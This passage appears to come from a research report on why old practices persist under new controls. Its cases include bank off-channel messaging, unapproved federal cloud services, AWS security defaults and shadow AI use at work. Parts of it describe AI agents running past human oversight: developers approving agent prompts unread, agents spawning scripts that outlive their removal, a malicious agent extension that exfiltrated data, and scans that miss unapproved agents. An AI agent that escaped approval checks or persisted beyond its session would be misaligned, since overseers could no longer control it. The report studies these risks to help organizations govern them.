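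Some messages went missing for reasons other than employees ignoring a rule. IQ-EQ describes a firm that allowed texting only on approved phones. Its phone provider mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 others, and some 330,000 messages were not archived. The firm had never tested whether its approval system worked. Its employees may have had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

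### What the firms had to do

The settlements also required changes inside the firms, because a fine alone does not change how employees communicate. *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, by Cook and Ruppert, describes the terms for 77 firms that settled with the SEC between 2021 and 2024. Cook and Ruppert work for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and the 77 firms are its members.

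Each firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on electronic communications and adopt the changes the consultant recommended. A year after reporting, the consultant had to assess the firm's program for preserving messages. The firm's internal auditors had to check its progress separately. Firms also had to tell the SEC when they disciplined employees over off-channel messages.

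The settlements also put the firms' FINRA membership in question. To remain members, they had to apply for permission and agree to a plan for closer supervision, which FINRA would then check, a much stronger control than e-mailing staff another reminder of the rules.

Many banks responded to the crackdown by tightening their own rules. Maurin (2023), in *Clients versus compliance*, reported that most had banned private messaging for business outright, while some were looking for technology to monitor it. A ban may have added little where the firm's policy already prohibited unapproved apps. Monitoring could add more, but only if employees kept their conversations on the monitored app.

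### A weakly enforced rule, not a late one

These cases don't show that early habits survive formal controls, because they fail the first condition of the test for persistence, that the practice began before the control. Record-keeping rules already applied when bankers started using WhatsApp. When the SEC announced the September 2022 settlements, its chair said such record-keeping had been important since the 1930s.

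The more likely explanation is weak enforcement of an old rule. According to the National Law Review, all 11 institutions in the CFTC's September 2022 cases acknowledged that they knew their front-office staff and supervisors widely used unmonitored apps. An employee who saw a supervisor do business on WhatsApp could reasonably conclude that the ban was a formality. New employees could pick up messaging habits this way, so the habit need not have begun in an informal early period.

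The crackdown itself could count as a new control, because it made an old rule much costlier to break. On that reading, the habit began before the control and, at some firms, continued after it. Global Relay reports that the failures at US Bank and Oppenheimer began in 2019 or earlier and lasted until the time of the orders. Those orders came more than two years after the first settlement and a year and a half after the penalties of September 2022.

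But those earlier penalties fell on other companies. Although the two firms knew that regulators were now acting, neither was yet under a settlement requiring it to change. Their delay shows that penalties on competitors did not quickly end the habit everywhere, but it does not show that the habit would continue under a consultant, an audit and regular internal checks.

It is also doubtful whether the cases meet the fourth condition, that a team starting fresh under the control would not have chosen the practice. A new team of bankers would also have clients who preferred WhatsApp, and would be just as tempted to answer there. Separating habit from present convenience would again require comparing old and new teams, in this case teams with similar clients.

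The settlements should have produced better evidence than the investigations did. Dozens of firms should each have a consultant's first report, a second assessment a year later, an internal audit and records of discipline. Cook and Ruppert write that FINRA has reviewed consultants' reports and examined some of the firms, but they give no figures on how many employees still used unapproved apps. Comparing the two assessments across firms could show how much of the habit persisted under a strong control.

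### How the penalties ended

In January 2025, the SEC announced settlements with another 12 firms, with penalties totaling over $63 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025). White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) suggested that these settlements might be the last, because a new administration was about to take office.

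The FINRA members in this group received lighter terms. They generally did not have to hire a consultant or report disciplined employees to the SEC, and their FINRA membership was not at stake. Some firms that had settled earlier asked for the same treatment, but the SEC refused. FINRA then said it would reduce its own supervision requirements for those firms, though it could not remove the requirements completely.

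This is a form of grandfathering in which the older cases keep the stricter terms. Two firms that broke the same rule in much the same way can have different controls today because one settled a few months earlier. A researcher who found better record-keeping at the earlier firm would have to consider both the settlement and the firm's habits as possible explanations.

In April 2026, the SEC wrote that its off-channel messaging cases had identified no direct harm to investors and called them a misallocation of its resources. Two CFTC commissioners had already dissented from their own agency's cases in 2024. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* summarizes the opposing argument that off-channel messages are often impossible to recover and that their loss can impede investigations.

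The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, since an investigator would have looked for it in the missing messages. It is a better argument against the size of the penalties than against keeping records.

The rule may also change. The industry group SIFMA asked the SEC in October 2025 to narrow what firms must keep, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025). Fund managers and investment advisers made a similar request in ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). By July 2026, the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the vague test for which messages brokers must keep, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

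If the SEC narrows the rule, some of the messaging that firms paid billions in penalties for may become permissible. The messaging would then last because the rule had changed to allow it, much as some companies approved the hidden systems they found. But firms cannot assume it will. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, warns brokers not to read the SEC's new priorities as a change in what regulators care about.

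### What carries over to agents

An employee who wanted company e-mail on a personal phone had to accept the company's settings, because the company controlled the e-mail. Companies can partly reproduce this advantage with agents, because a coding agent needs access to the company's code and often to its databases. A company can limit that access to computers on which it has installed its own agent settings, so developers who want to use an agent on its code have to accept them.

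This advantage did not extend to messaging, because employees needed nothing from their firm to send a WhatsApp message and the firm's settings did not reach the personal side of the phone. The same is true when an employee asks a chatbot for help on a personal phone. With a managed coding agent, the equivalent problem is that a developer can approve every prompt without reading it, and no setting can prevent that.

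Supervisors may be a weak point here too. In the software team, the person responsible for the approval policy may be the senior developer who first turned the prompts off. If that person still approves everything without reading it, colleagues will probably ignore the policy, as bankers ignored the ban on WhatsApp.

Developers should find it easier to change than bankers did in one respect, because they can turn the prompts back on without asking anyone outside the company. A banker who leaves WhatsApp has to persuade clients to use another channel. A developer's colleagues may still expect the faster pace of unsupervised work, but they all work for the same company.

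The number of things a company has to manage is harder to control with agents than with phones, because agents can create scripts and other agents that may keep running after the company removes the original. A company that enrolls each employee's phone has a fairly complete list until somebody buys a new one, and it can erase company data from a phone when the owner leaves.

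## Cloud services: new defaults and old accounts

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet instead of buying them. A team that needs a server can open an account and have one running the same afternoon, without asking the IT department. The main attraction was speed. The US government's *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (Kundra, 2011) reported that a shared cloud service gave NASA researchers computing in minutes, whereas buying and setting up their own had taken months. NASA offered that service officially, so the example shows why teams wanted to rent computing, but not how many did so without approval.

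Every rented cloud machine has a start date and stored settings, so an observer can compare machines started before a new default with those started after it. The messaging cases lacked this kind of evidence.

### Cloud First, and approval afterwards

Kundra's strategy set out the US government's Cloud First policy, which required agencies to consider secure cloud options before making any new IT investment. Agencies moved quickly. According to eWeek, the Treasury put its website on Amazon's cloud in January 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that all seven agencies it examined had met the deadline to move at least one service to the cloud by the end of 2011.

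A common approval process, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), came later. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set it up in December 2011, and it began operating in June 2012. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor tests a cloud service against standard security requirements. Once one agency or a central board has approved the service, other agencies can reuse the assessment. Agencies whose existing services fell short had until June 2014 to comply.

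Government policy encouraged agencies to use the cloud, and existing rules already required them to authorize their systems, so this was not informal adoption in the usual sense. But agencies made their first choices before the common process existed, and that process later applied to those choices. A service from that period can therefore meet the first two conditions of the test for persistence.

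Four years after the deadline, auditors surveyed 24 large agencies for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). Fifteen said they used cloud services without FedRAMP approval, seven said they used only approved ones, and two did not answer. One agency reported 90 unapproved services and the other 14 reported 157 between them. The 24 agencies' use of FedRAMP was also growing quickly, from 390 authorizations in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019.

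The number of authorizations had reached 1,478 by April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). Nine agencies, including the General Services Administration (which runs FedRAMP), told OMB that they were using unapproved services in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, and 14 said they were using only approved ones. The figures exclude the Department of Defense, which reported separately.

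The fall from 15 agencies to nine is weak evidence of improvement because the first count came from a GAO survey and the second from agencies' reports to OMB, which makes the rule. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had used unapproved services, yet neither was among the nine. They may have stopped before the quarter covered by the second count, or their reports to OMB may have been wrong. GAO noted that OMB had not ensured that the reports were complete and accurate.

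Most of the reasons agencies gave concerned current obstacles. Some could not find an approved service that met their needs. An official at one agency said that providers found approval too expensive to pursue without enough federal customers. In the 2024 audit, providers' estimates of the cost ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Another agency had issued its own authorization because a provider was taking so long to complete the process. A new team that needed one of these services would face the same obstacles, so its use of the service would fail the fourth condition of the test.

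Officials at the Treasury and Veterans Affairs said that some of their unapproved services were in use before FedRAMP existed. These are the most likely cases of early choices persisting, but GAO did not report how many there were or whether approved alternatives were available. The audits therefore mainly show that agencies adopted the approval process slowly and incompletely, and they do not establish how much early choices persisted.

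Enforcement was weak, as it was with the bankers' messages. GAO concluded in 2019 that OMB was not monitoring whether agencies complied. After OMB's March 2024 update, GAO still listed its recommendation that OMB do so as open. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined security practices in eight cloud systems at four agencies but did not repeat the count of unapproved services.

### A storage default that left existing buckets alone

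Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out cloud storage in units called buckets. Buckets are private by default, but owners have often opened them to the whole internet by mistake. In 2018, AWS added an extra safeguard called Block Public Access. While it is on, AWS rejects any change that would make the bucket public.

At first, the lock was on by default only for buckets that customers created through the AWS website, and not for those they created with scripts, as many do. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that from April 2023 the lock would be on by default for all new buckets, but stated, "There is no change for existing buckets." According to AWS (2023), the rollout began on April 5 and reached every region by April 27. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that customers can still make a new bucket public if they first remove the lock.

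This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides similar cases into groups that researchers can compare. Buckets created by the same script in March and May 2023 would have differed mainly in their default setting. If far fewer of the March buckets than the May buckets were locked a year later, the default would be the likely reason.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the lock covered 79% of AWS buckets, up from 73% a year earlier, and attributes the rise partly to the new default. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and the figures cover thousands of its customers. They do not divide buckets by age.

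That rise could have happened without anyone changing an old bucket. Suppose customers had 100 buckets, 73 of them locked, and then created 29 more, all locked by default. Then 102 of 129 buckets, or 79%, would be locked. Or customers may have created fewer new buckets and locked some old ones.

The share of buckets that were actually public was about 1.5% in both years. If customers had created 29 new buckets for every 100 existing ones and made none of them public, the share would have fallen to about 1.2%. Some customers may therefore have removed the lock from new buckets on purpose, for example to publish images for a website, so a public bucket is not necessarily an uncorrected mistake.

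In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports that adoption of the lock was leveling off and that the 2023 default does not cover older buckets. Old unlocked buckets cannot fully explain a plateau, because their share should keep shrinking as customers add locked ones. Customers were either adding few buckets relative to the number they already had or removing the lock from some of the new ones.

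An old bucket that stays unlocked fails the test's second condition because AWS's new default never applied to it. It would count as persistence only if the customer's company had ordered staff to lock every bucket.

### A safer way to give machines their credentials

The evidence is better for a second change at AWS. A program on a rented machine often needs credentials to use other services, for example to read files from a bucket. It gets them from the *instance metadata service*, which answers requests from inside the machine. Version 1 answers a single plain request, so an attacker who can make a website on the machine send that request may obtain the credentials. Version 2 requires the program to start a session first, which makes this attack much harder.

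AWS released version 2 in November 2019 but kept version 1 available. A machine gets the full protection only when its owner requires version 2, which turns version 1 off. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists the company's planned steps for making version 2 the default. The table shows these steps alongside Datadog's measurements.

| Date of figure | Machines requiring version 2 | New steps by AWS since the previous figure |
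|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | About 7% | Version 2 available, but optional |
| 2023 | 21% | Default for machines running a new version of Amazon's operating system |
| September 2024 | 32% | Default for quick launches from the AWS website and for newly released machine types; optional default for a whole account |
| 2025 | About half | None in the published plan |

The first two figures come from Datadog Security Labs, Datadog's research group, and the last from Tafani-Dereeper. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives no newer figure. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, so they may be more careful about security than other cloud users. The sample can also change from year to year.

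Datadog also reported that the average organization required version 2 on 47% of its machines in 2024, up from 25% in 2023. This average counts small and large organizations equally. Across all machines the figure was lower, at 32%, so organizations with many machines had probably made less progress.

The rise from 7% to about half in three years shows that adoption was slow, but not whether old machines were keeping their settings or people were still setting up new machines the old way. Comparing machines by age helps separate these explanations. In September 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

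This is good evidence that old settings survive, but their survival explains only part of the problem. Out of 100 old machines, 90 still allowed version 1. If they had been like the new ones, 58 would have allowed it. The age difference therefore accounts for about 32 of the 90, or roughly a third.

The true share could be higher or lower. Twenty-two percent of organizations required version 2 on none of their machines, and 23% required it on all of them. If the least careful organizations also keep their machines longest, some of the apparent effect of age comes from differences between organizations. But new machines can also have old settings, because customers often launch them from saved templates. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* explains that a value set at launch overrides the account's default, so a new machine launched from a template written in 2020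 may still allow version 1.

As with the buckets, AWS exempted what already existed. Its account-wide default, announced in March 2024 (AWS, 2024), applies only to new launches. A stricter setting prevents anyone from launching a machine with version 1, but existing machines that allow version 1 continue to do so, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. Administrators could turn on the strictest account setting and believe they had dealt with the problem, while leaving every old machine unchanged.

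The old machines therefore show that a setting can outlast the conditions in which somebody chose it. They would also show that a setting can survive a control meant to change it if the companies using them had ordered staff to convert every machine, but Datadog did not record which ones had done so.

### Neglect, compatibility or sensible delay

The owners of old machines may have had a good reason to wait. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* warns that the software on a machine must support version 2 before its owner turns off version 1. Otherwise, a program may lose access to its credentials and stop working.

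In Datadog's 2024 data, only 32% of machines required version 2, but 70% had used nothing else in the previous two weeks. At least 38% of all machines, more than half of those that still allowed version 1, therefore had no visible need for it. Current use of version 1 could explain why it was still allowed on the remaining 30% at most.

However, two weeks may be too short to catch programs that request credentials only when the machine starts or when a monthly job runs. An owner who cannot rule out such programs takes a small risk by turning version 1 off, and may see little benefit. AWS has made the work easier by counting the requests that still use version 1 and by letting owners change the setting without restarting the machine. The main burden is having to check first and watch for failures afterward.

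Waiting can also be reasonable when a machine will soon be replaced, since its replacement may get the safer default automatically. For machines that have already run for more than a year, a better explanation is that some are hard to attack from the internet. Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in Datadog's 2024 study, observed that many companies recognized the importance of requiring version 2 on machines at the edge of their networks. Hopkins also expected adoption to level off soon, as companies turned to other ways of limiting the damage from stolen credentials. Adoption had not leveled off by the following year, when about half of machines required version 2.

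If sensible delay were the main explanation, companies would convert exposed machines before well-protected ones, whereas if the cause were neglect, exposure would make little difference. Datadog could test this by publishing separate figures for exposed and protected machines. For now, neglect seems likely to explain much of the gap, because so many machines apparently no longer needed the old version. The setting is easy to neglect because, like an agent's old permission rules, it doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

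### Access keys that remain in use

Old access keys, like the customer database key in the software team's example, are also common. In Datadog's 2024 sample, 60% of AWS user accounts with keys had an active key more than a year old. More than half of those accounts had credentials unused for over 90 days.

The 2026 edition tracks keys more than three years old. The share of accounts with such a key rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026 at AWS, and from about 17% to 29% at Google Cloud. At Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, it peaked at about 17% in 2024, then fell to about 13%.

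The share of accounts with old keys can rise even if companies aren't keeping more old keys. If a company has 100 accounts with keys, 20 of them old, and deletes 33 of the newer accounts, the old share rises from 20% to 30% although the number of old keys hasn't changed. This may partly explain the rise at AWS, where organizations are slowly replacing individual accounts with a central login for their staff. But 43% of the AWS accounts had an active key created in the past year, so companies were still issuing many new keys.

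Compatibility is a weaker reason to keep an unused key than to keep an old machine setting, because no program has needed the key for months. The figures show that keys are often kept for years, but not whether the owners' companies had a rule against this.

Companies are also creating similar keys for new AI services. Azure's AI resources come with long-lived keys by default, and Datadog found that 97% of organizations on Azure leave this unchanged. Only 17% of organizations that use Amazon's AI service Bedrock use its long-lived keys, compared with nearly half of those that use Google's Gemini. The default may not explain the whole difference, because the providers have different customers and the Azure figure includes organizations that have keys but may not use them. But an organization that never decided to have such keys may have to find and revoke them later.

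### Grandfathering, step by step

Both AWS changes are examples of grandfathering, which usually happens in stages:

1. The provider releases a safer option and lets customers choose it.
2. It makes the option the default for new machines or buckets and leaves existing ones alone.
3. It helps customers find what would break if they changed the rest, and lets them forbid the old option for anything new.
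4. It may eventually close the old option to new customers, or set a date on which it ends for everyone.

Providers exempt existing systems mainly to avoid breaking them. Customers will notice at once and complain if a new default breaks their website, but they will probably never know if it prevents a break-in. The provider also often can't tell which old settings a customer still needs.

Providers do change existing systems when the risk of breaking something is low. Backblaze, another storage provider, began encrypting all new files automatically in September 2026. Customers did not have to change their software, so Backblaze is gradually extending the default to existing buckets.

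In April 2026, AWS turned off an encryption option that lets customers supply their own keys. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), the change also covered existing buckets, but only in accounts that had never stored anything with that option. If even one bucket in an account had used it, AWS left every existing bucket in the account unchanged. This was safer for customers than guessing which buckets needed the option, but it means one old bucket can preserve an outdated setting on hundreds of others that never needed it.

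An exemption can last for years. Seven years after releasing version 2 of the credential service, AWS still leaves it to customers to turn off version 1, and its transition guide gives no end date for version 1.

Classmethod (2026) describes two ways AWS retires whole services. In maintenance mode, existing customers can keep using the service and still get security fixes, but new customers cannot join. In a sunset, everyone loses access on a fixed date. AWS planned to put Bedrock Agents Classic, an early service for building AI agents, into maintenance mode on July 30, 2026, which would let companies that had already built agents there keep using it.

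FedRAMP will also require cloud providers with existing approvals to supply their security data in a form that computers can check automatically, according to GAO's 2026 audit. Agencies are then supposed to switch to approvals under the new system, FedRAMP 20x, by September 2027. After the program's first deadline, in June 2014, agencies kept using unapproved services because OMB did not check whether they had complied. A provider that shuts down a service avoids this problem because customers cannot keep using it.

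Without a forced migration, new defaults spread mostly as customers replace old machines. Turnover may work less well for agents, because their saved permission rules carry over to each new session. A company that relies on turnover to remove old agent settings may wait even longer than it would for old cloud machines to disappear.

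## Chatbots and agents in ordinary workplaces

Many employees were using ChatGPT at work before their employers had approved any chatbot, and some kept using it after an approved one became available. Employees choose a chatbot every time they open one, whereas old cloud settings can survive because nobody looks at them.

The most detailed account of this comes from Australian interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, the national science agency. They spoke to 32 people at 27 organizations that run critical infrastructure. Participants at all but one organization said unapproved use of public AI tools was common, even alongside approved tools, which were most often Microsoft Copilot.

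The exception was an organization that had blocked unapproved AI tools early in ChatGPT's rise. Its participant reported no unapproved use. If that is right, the block may have come before staff formed a habit, which would fit Tyre and Orlikowski's finding that people settle into a new technology within months. But this is one person's account of one organization, and an employer cannot see what staff do on their own phones. The case is also weak evidence about removing an established practice, because the organization may never have had one.

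Other organizations deliberately let the use continue. One participant expected to block public tools only after giving staff an approved one. Some also saw little reason to act because nothing serious had gone wrong. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that repeated minor breaches can become normal without anyone formally accepting the risk. Tolerated use does not meet the second condition of the test for persistence, because no control applies to it, but delaying controls gives habits more time to form.

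### How common unapproved use is

The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Its workplace results come from more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally used AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page).

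Canale and Soulis also report that, in the study, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Forty-four percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. None of these figures measures informal adoption exactly, because an employer may allow free tools and people can break a policy with an approved one.

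A newer online survey, conducted in May 2026 by the résumé service Resume Now, gives a higher figure. Of 1,020 employed US adults, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves for work, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Many respondents therefore had no approved tool to switch to, so their behavior cannot show whether people keep using their own tools once they have an approved one.

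The 76% figure is probably too high for the US workforce as a whole. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026 and found that 28% used AI at least a few times a week. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,021 US adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses. Half had used AI in the previous week, and only half of the employed users used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Occasional use could explain part of the gap, and Resume Now's respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

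Figures for companies can make AI use look more widespread than figures for employees. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by Project NANDA at MIT, in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while over 90% had employees who regularly used personal AI tools for work. A company can count toward the 90% even if most of its staff never use AI. Still, at least 30% of the companies must have had both official subscriptions and personal use, so buying a subscription often did not end personal use.

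### What happened as companies supplied accounts

The security company Netskope has better evidence on change over time, because it records which AI services its customers' employees use. Its 2026 report compares personal accounts with employer-managed accounts, using data from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives newer figures. The table converts both sets of figures into non-overlapping shares of AI users.

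| Accounts used | October 2024 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 30% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Employer-managed only | 21% | 53% | 56% |

The share of AI users with any personal use fell from 78% to 47% in the first year, then only to 44%. Lagonsin reports that the decline leveled off around March 2026 and personal use has since begun to edge up. Akamai, another technology company, found that 47% of companies' AI conversations in 2026 ran through personal accounts, a similar share, though of conversations rather than people.

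The share of users on personal accounts could have fallen steeply in the first year without anyone giving one up, because the number of AI users in the average organization tripled that year. Suppose a company began with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, and a year later had 300, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts. All of the original 78 could have kept using their personal accounts while most newcomers started on managed ones. As with the cloud machines, a new default can change the overall share without changing existing practice.

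Netskope interprets the growing overlap between personal and managed accounts as a sign that approved tools still lack convenience or features. But the overlap would also grow because more people had managed accounts. Among people with managed accounts, the share who also used a personal account was about 16% at the start, about 15% a year later, and 20% by mid-2026. The rise to 20% supports Netskope's interpretation better than the growth in overlap does, unless the mix of customers had changed.

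Netskope sells software for controlling this kind of use, so its customers probably supervise AI more closely than most companies do. Its figures come from its own platform and probably don't include chatbot use on employees' own phones. Some of the apparent decline could be use that moved to personal phones.

### Habit, or a better tool

The Australian participants gave several reasons for continuing to use public tools. These tools could do things that the approved ones could not, and they were already on people's phones. They cost the employee little or nothing, while an approved tool needed a budget. Approval was also slow, partly because some organizations planned their spending four or five years ahead.

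Hospitals have a similar problem with approval. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechTarget that AI governance was designed to review one use at a time and doesn't work for generative AI.

Most of these reasons would apply equally to a new employee. An employee who has waited months for an approved tool is not locked in to ChatGPT, because there is nothing to switch to. The same is true of employees left out when their company bought licenses for only some staff. And an employee who has tried both tools and finds the public one better has a reasonable preference, even if using it breaks the rules.

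A belief that the public tool is better can also be out of date. One Australian participant described telling staff who preferred ChatGPT or Claude that they could turn on some of the same models in Copilot. Anyone who then switched would probably have lacked information before. Habit or the effort of moving would more likely explain why someone kept an old account even though the approved tool offered the same model and features.

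Surveys that ask people why they use a tool are unlikely to reveal habit, because people who use it out of habit may still cite its benefits. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information services to hospitals, asked health professionals why they used unapproved AI tools. Among users with more than five years' experience, 42% cited faster work, 29% curiosity, and 23% better functions than the approved tools had. It is unclear whether those who cited faster work were comparing the unapproved tools with approved ones or with using no AI at all.

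Lock-in would occur only if switching tools became harder with use. That could happen if an employee builds up saved conversations, uploaded files and custom instructions in a personal account. After two years, moving them could take an afternoon, and some might be impossible to move. But skill in phrasing requests carries over fairly well to another chatbot, so lock-in is probably weaker for chatbots than for agents with scripts and connectors built around them.

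A company could check this in its own records by comparing similar employees who joined before and after the approved tool arrived. If those who joined earlier use personal accounts much more, early habits or accumulated material probably matter.

### Blocking, monitoring and supplying a tool

Samsung's response is the best-known early example. Canale and Soulis recount that in 2023 the company banned generative AI tools at work after learning that staff had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. That November it presented its own language model, Gauss, which employees used for tasks such as drafting e-mails and writing code. The ban was therefore in place for only about half a year without a company alternative. Even if unapproved use fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the ban and how much to Gauss.

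Blocking a single product seems to work when people have an alternative. All the Australian organizations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, following government advice, but most left other chatbots available, so staff lost little. According to Netskope, 90% of organizations block at least some AI applications. The average organization went from using six AI applications to only eight in a year, while the number Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600. Netskope credits the blocks with limiting the number in use, but many of the new applications may never have attracted users even without a block.

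Blocking all public chatbots is harder. Several Australian participants thought it would push people onto personal devices, where the employer can't see the use or discuss it with them. UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*, which surveyed 1,000 employees and 500 security leaders, found that 45% of workers get around blocks on applications. An opinion article in TechRadar concludes that blanket bans fail, citing Software AG's finding that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban.

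That conclusion goes too far, because even if 46% would continue, a ban might still stop many of the others. Employees were also predicting their own behavior, and some might act differently after a colleague was disciplined. The surveys do suggest that a fall in traffic on an employer's own network does not prove that people have stopped.

Many of the Australian organizations preferred to combine monitoring with guidance. They recorded which AI services people used, warned them against uploading sensitive data, and talked to those who did. This clearly helped them find out what staff were doing with AI. One organization's software raised over 1,300 alerts about possible data leaks in a month. However, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues have no figures comparing behavior before and after these measures. They also found that staff training rarely dealt with unapproved AI explicitly.

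Netskope's data weakly suggest that people become more careful. Over a year, recorded violations of data rules doubled, but the number of users tripled and the number of prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Guidance could be the reason, but people may also have started using AI for more harmless tasks. Netskope believes that many violations went unrecorded, because half of the organizations had no enforceable data rules for AI.

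Supplying an approved tool has the strongest evidence of the three, because the share of AI users with personal accounts fell substantially as managed accounts spread, although 44% still had them. Epoch AI found that 76% of employed AI users with an employer-provided subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free plans. This suggests that people use what their employer provides, although some may have asked for a subscription because they already used AI heavily. It does not show that they gave up their other accounts.

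Some Australian organizations supplied a tool first and restricted public ones afterwards. This order makes sense if people mainly want a chatbot that works, because they already have a replacement when the public ones are restricted. But it gives unapproved habits more time to develop than an early block does. The interviews include one apparent success with early blocking and no measured results for supplying a tool first, so they don't show which order works better.

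### Why managers and machine scans disagree about agents

The Australian interviewees reported widespread chatbot use but no unapproved agents. However, measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, from the vendor's survey that Canale and Soulis cite, showed that 50.8% of developers had at least one server installed for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to tools and data. Some of these servers were missing from the central inventory.

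Staff at a water company mostly used AI to draft documents and look things up, for which a chatbot is enough. Software developers work with files and commands, which coding agents are designed to handle. Canzanese (2026) reports in *Beyond Shadow AI* that 75% of the organizations Netskope monitored used Claude Code and 58% used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures include approved use, and an organization may count even if only a few of its developers use an agent.

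The methods differ as well. One Australian manager said of agent platforms, "we're not seeing any of that at all," but managers can report only what they notice or what their monitoring software detects. Canale and Soulis explain that network monitoring shows an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program on the laptop opened it. Such monitoring also misses models that run on the laptop itself. Lagonsin reports that 41% of Netskope's organizations use Ollama, a program for running models locally.

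Searching computers for agents works better but still misses some. Agents are hard to distinguish from many ordinary developer tools because both connect to online services and run commands. Canale and Soulis built a detector that also identifies which service a program connects to. In a small test on one computer, it found all 12 artificial agents in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that was active intermittently.

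The disagreement may arise partly because people define "agent" differently. The interviewees who ruled out agents seem to have had elaborate autonomous systems in mind. Yet Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also heard of developers who installed AI tools before asking for approval and of administrators who could install anything. Some of these tools may have been agents, since a coding tool that edits files and runs commands is an agent even if a person watches it closely. The count of servers, in contrast, can be too high, because it may include servers that a developer never used or had permission for that the inventory did not record.

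Finally, the interviews ended in April 2026, when use of agents was growing very quickly. A year before Netskope's July report, Claude Code and Codex were each in use at fewer than 1% of its organizations. Traffic over the Model Context Protocol quadrupled in the ten weeks before the report, according to Canzanese. An organization that truly had no agents when its manager spoke to the researchers could have had several by July.

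Both findings could therefore be correct. To find out, researchers would have to scan machines at the kinds of organization that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, and ask the managers there what they expected the scans to show.

### Restrictions on personal agents

Employers also have to decide how to deal with personal agents, which individuals install to handle their own e-mail, files and errands. OpenClaw, an open-source example, became very popular within weeks in early 2026. Like a coding agent, it runs with its user's permissions. TechRadar reported that Cisco researchers tested the top-ranked OpenClaw extension and found that it secretly sent data to a server an attacker controlled. China banned OpenClaw from government systems.

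Some of the Australian organizations chose a narrower restriction, turning off agent features in approved tools but leaving chat features on. Their managers had seen no unapproved agents, so these organizations may have acted before staff formed a habit of using agents. Staff could still do the work they mostly used AI for, so they had little reason to look for a way around the restriction.

Bans on OpenClaw are so far a weak test of whether people keep using an agent after it is banned. OpenClaw had become popular only weeks earlier, so people had little time to make it part of their routine and might give it up easily. Their compliance would not show how developers would respond to a ban after a year of working with a coding agent.

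An employer that wants to know whether its ban on OpenClaw worked has to check whether users have moved to another personal agent that the ban doesn't name, or are running OpenClaw at home and connecting it to their work e-mail. The employer also has to revoke any access keys that users gave OpenClaw.

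## AI developers as the first users of their own agents

The first people to use an AI agent are often the staff of the company that developed it, so the company can't look at what happened to earlier users, as other employers can when deciding whether to ban an agent. *Internal use* is a developer's use of its own models for its own work, including models it has not released. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff before releasing it, as it had done with its other leading models.

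Anthropic has since described several failures in its internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic did not have to disclose many of them. One of the failures is the closest known case at an AI developer of an agent inheriting an old, unsafe setting.

### What sets developers apart

A developer's staff may start using a new model before anyone outside the company has experience with it, and under rules written for a weaker model. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that it did not intend to release and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest model available to outside partners. The gap between internal and public models can also be small. METR, an AI evaluation organization, examined the best internal models of four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) and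 found that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19.

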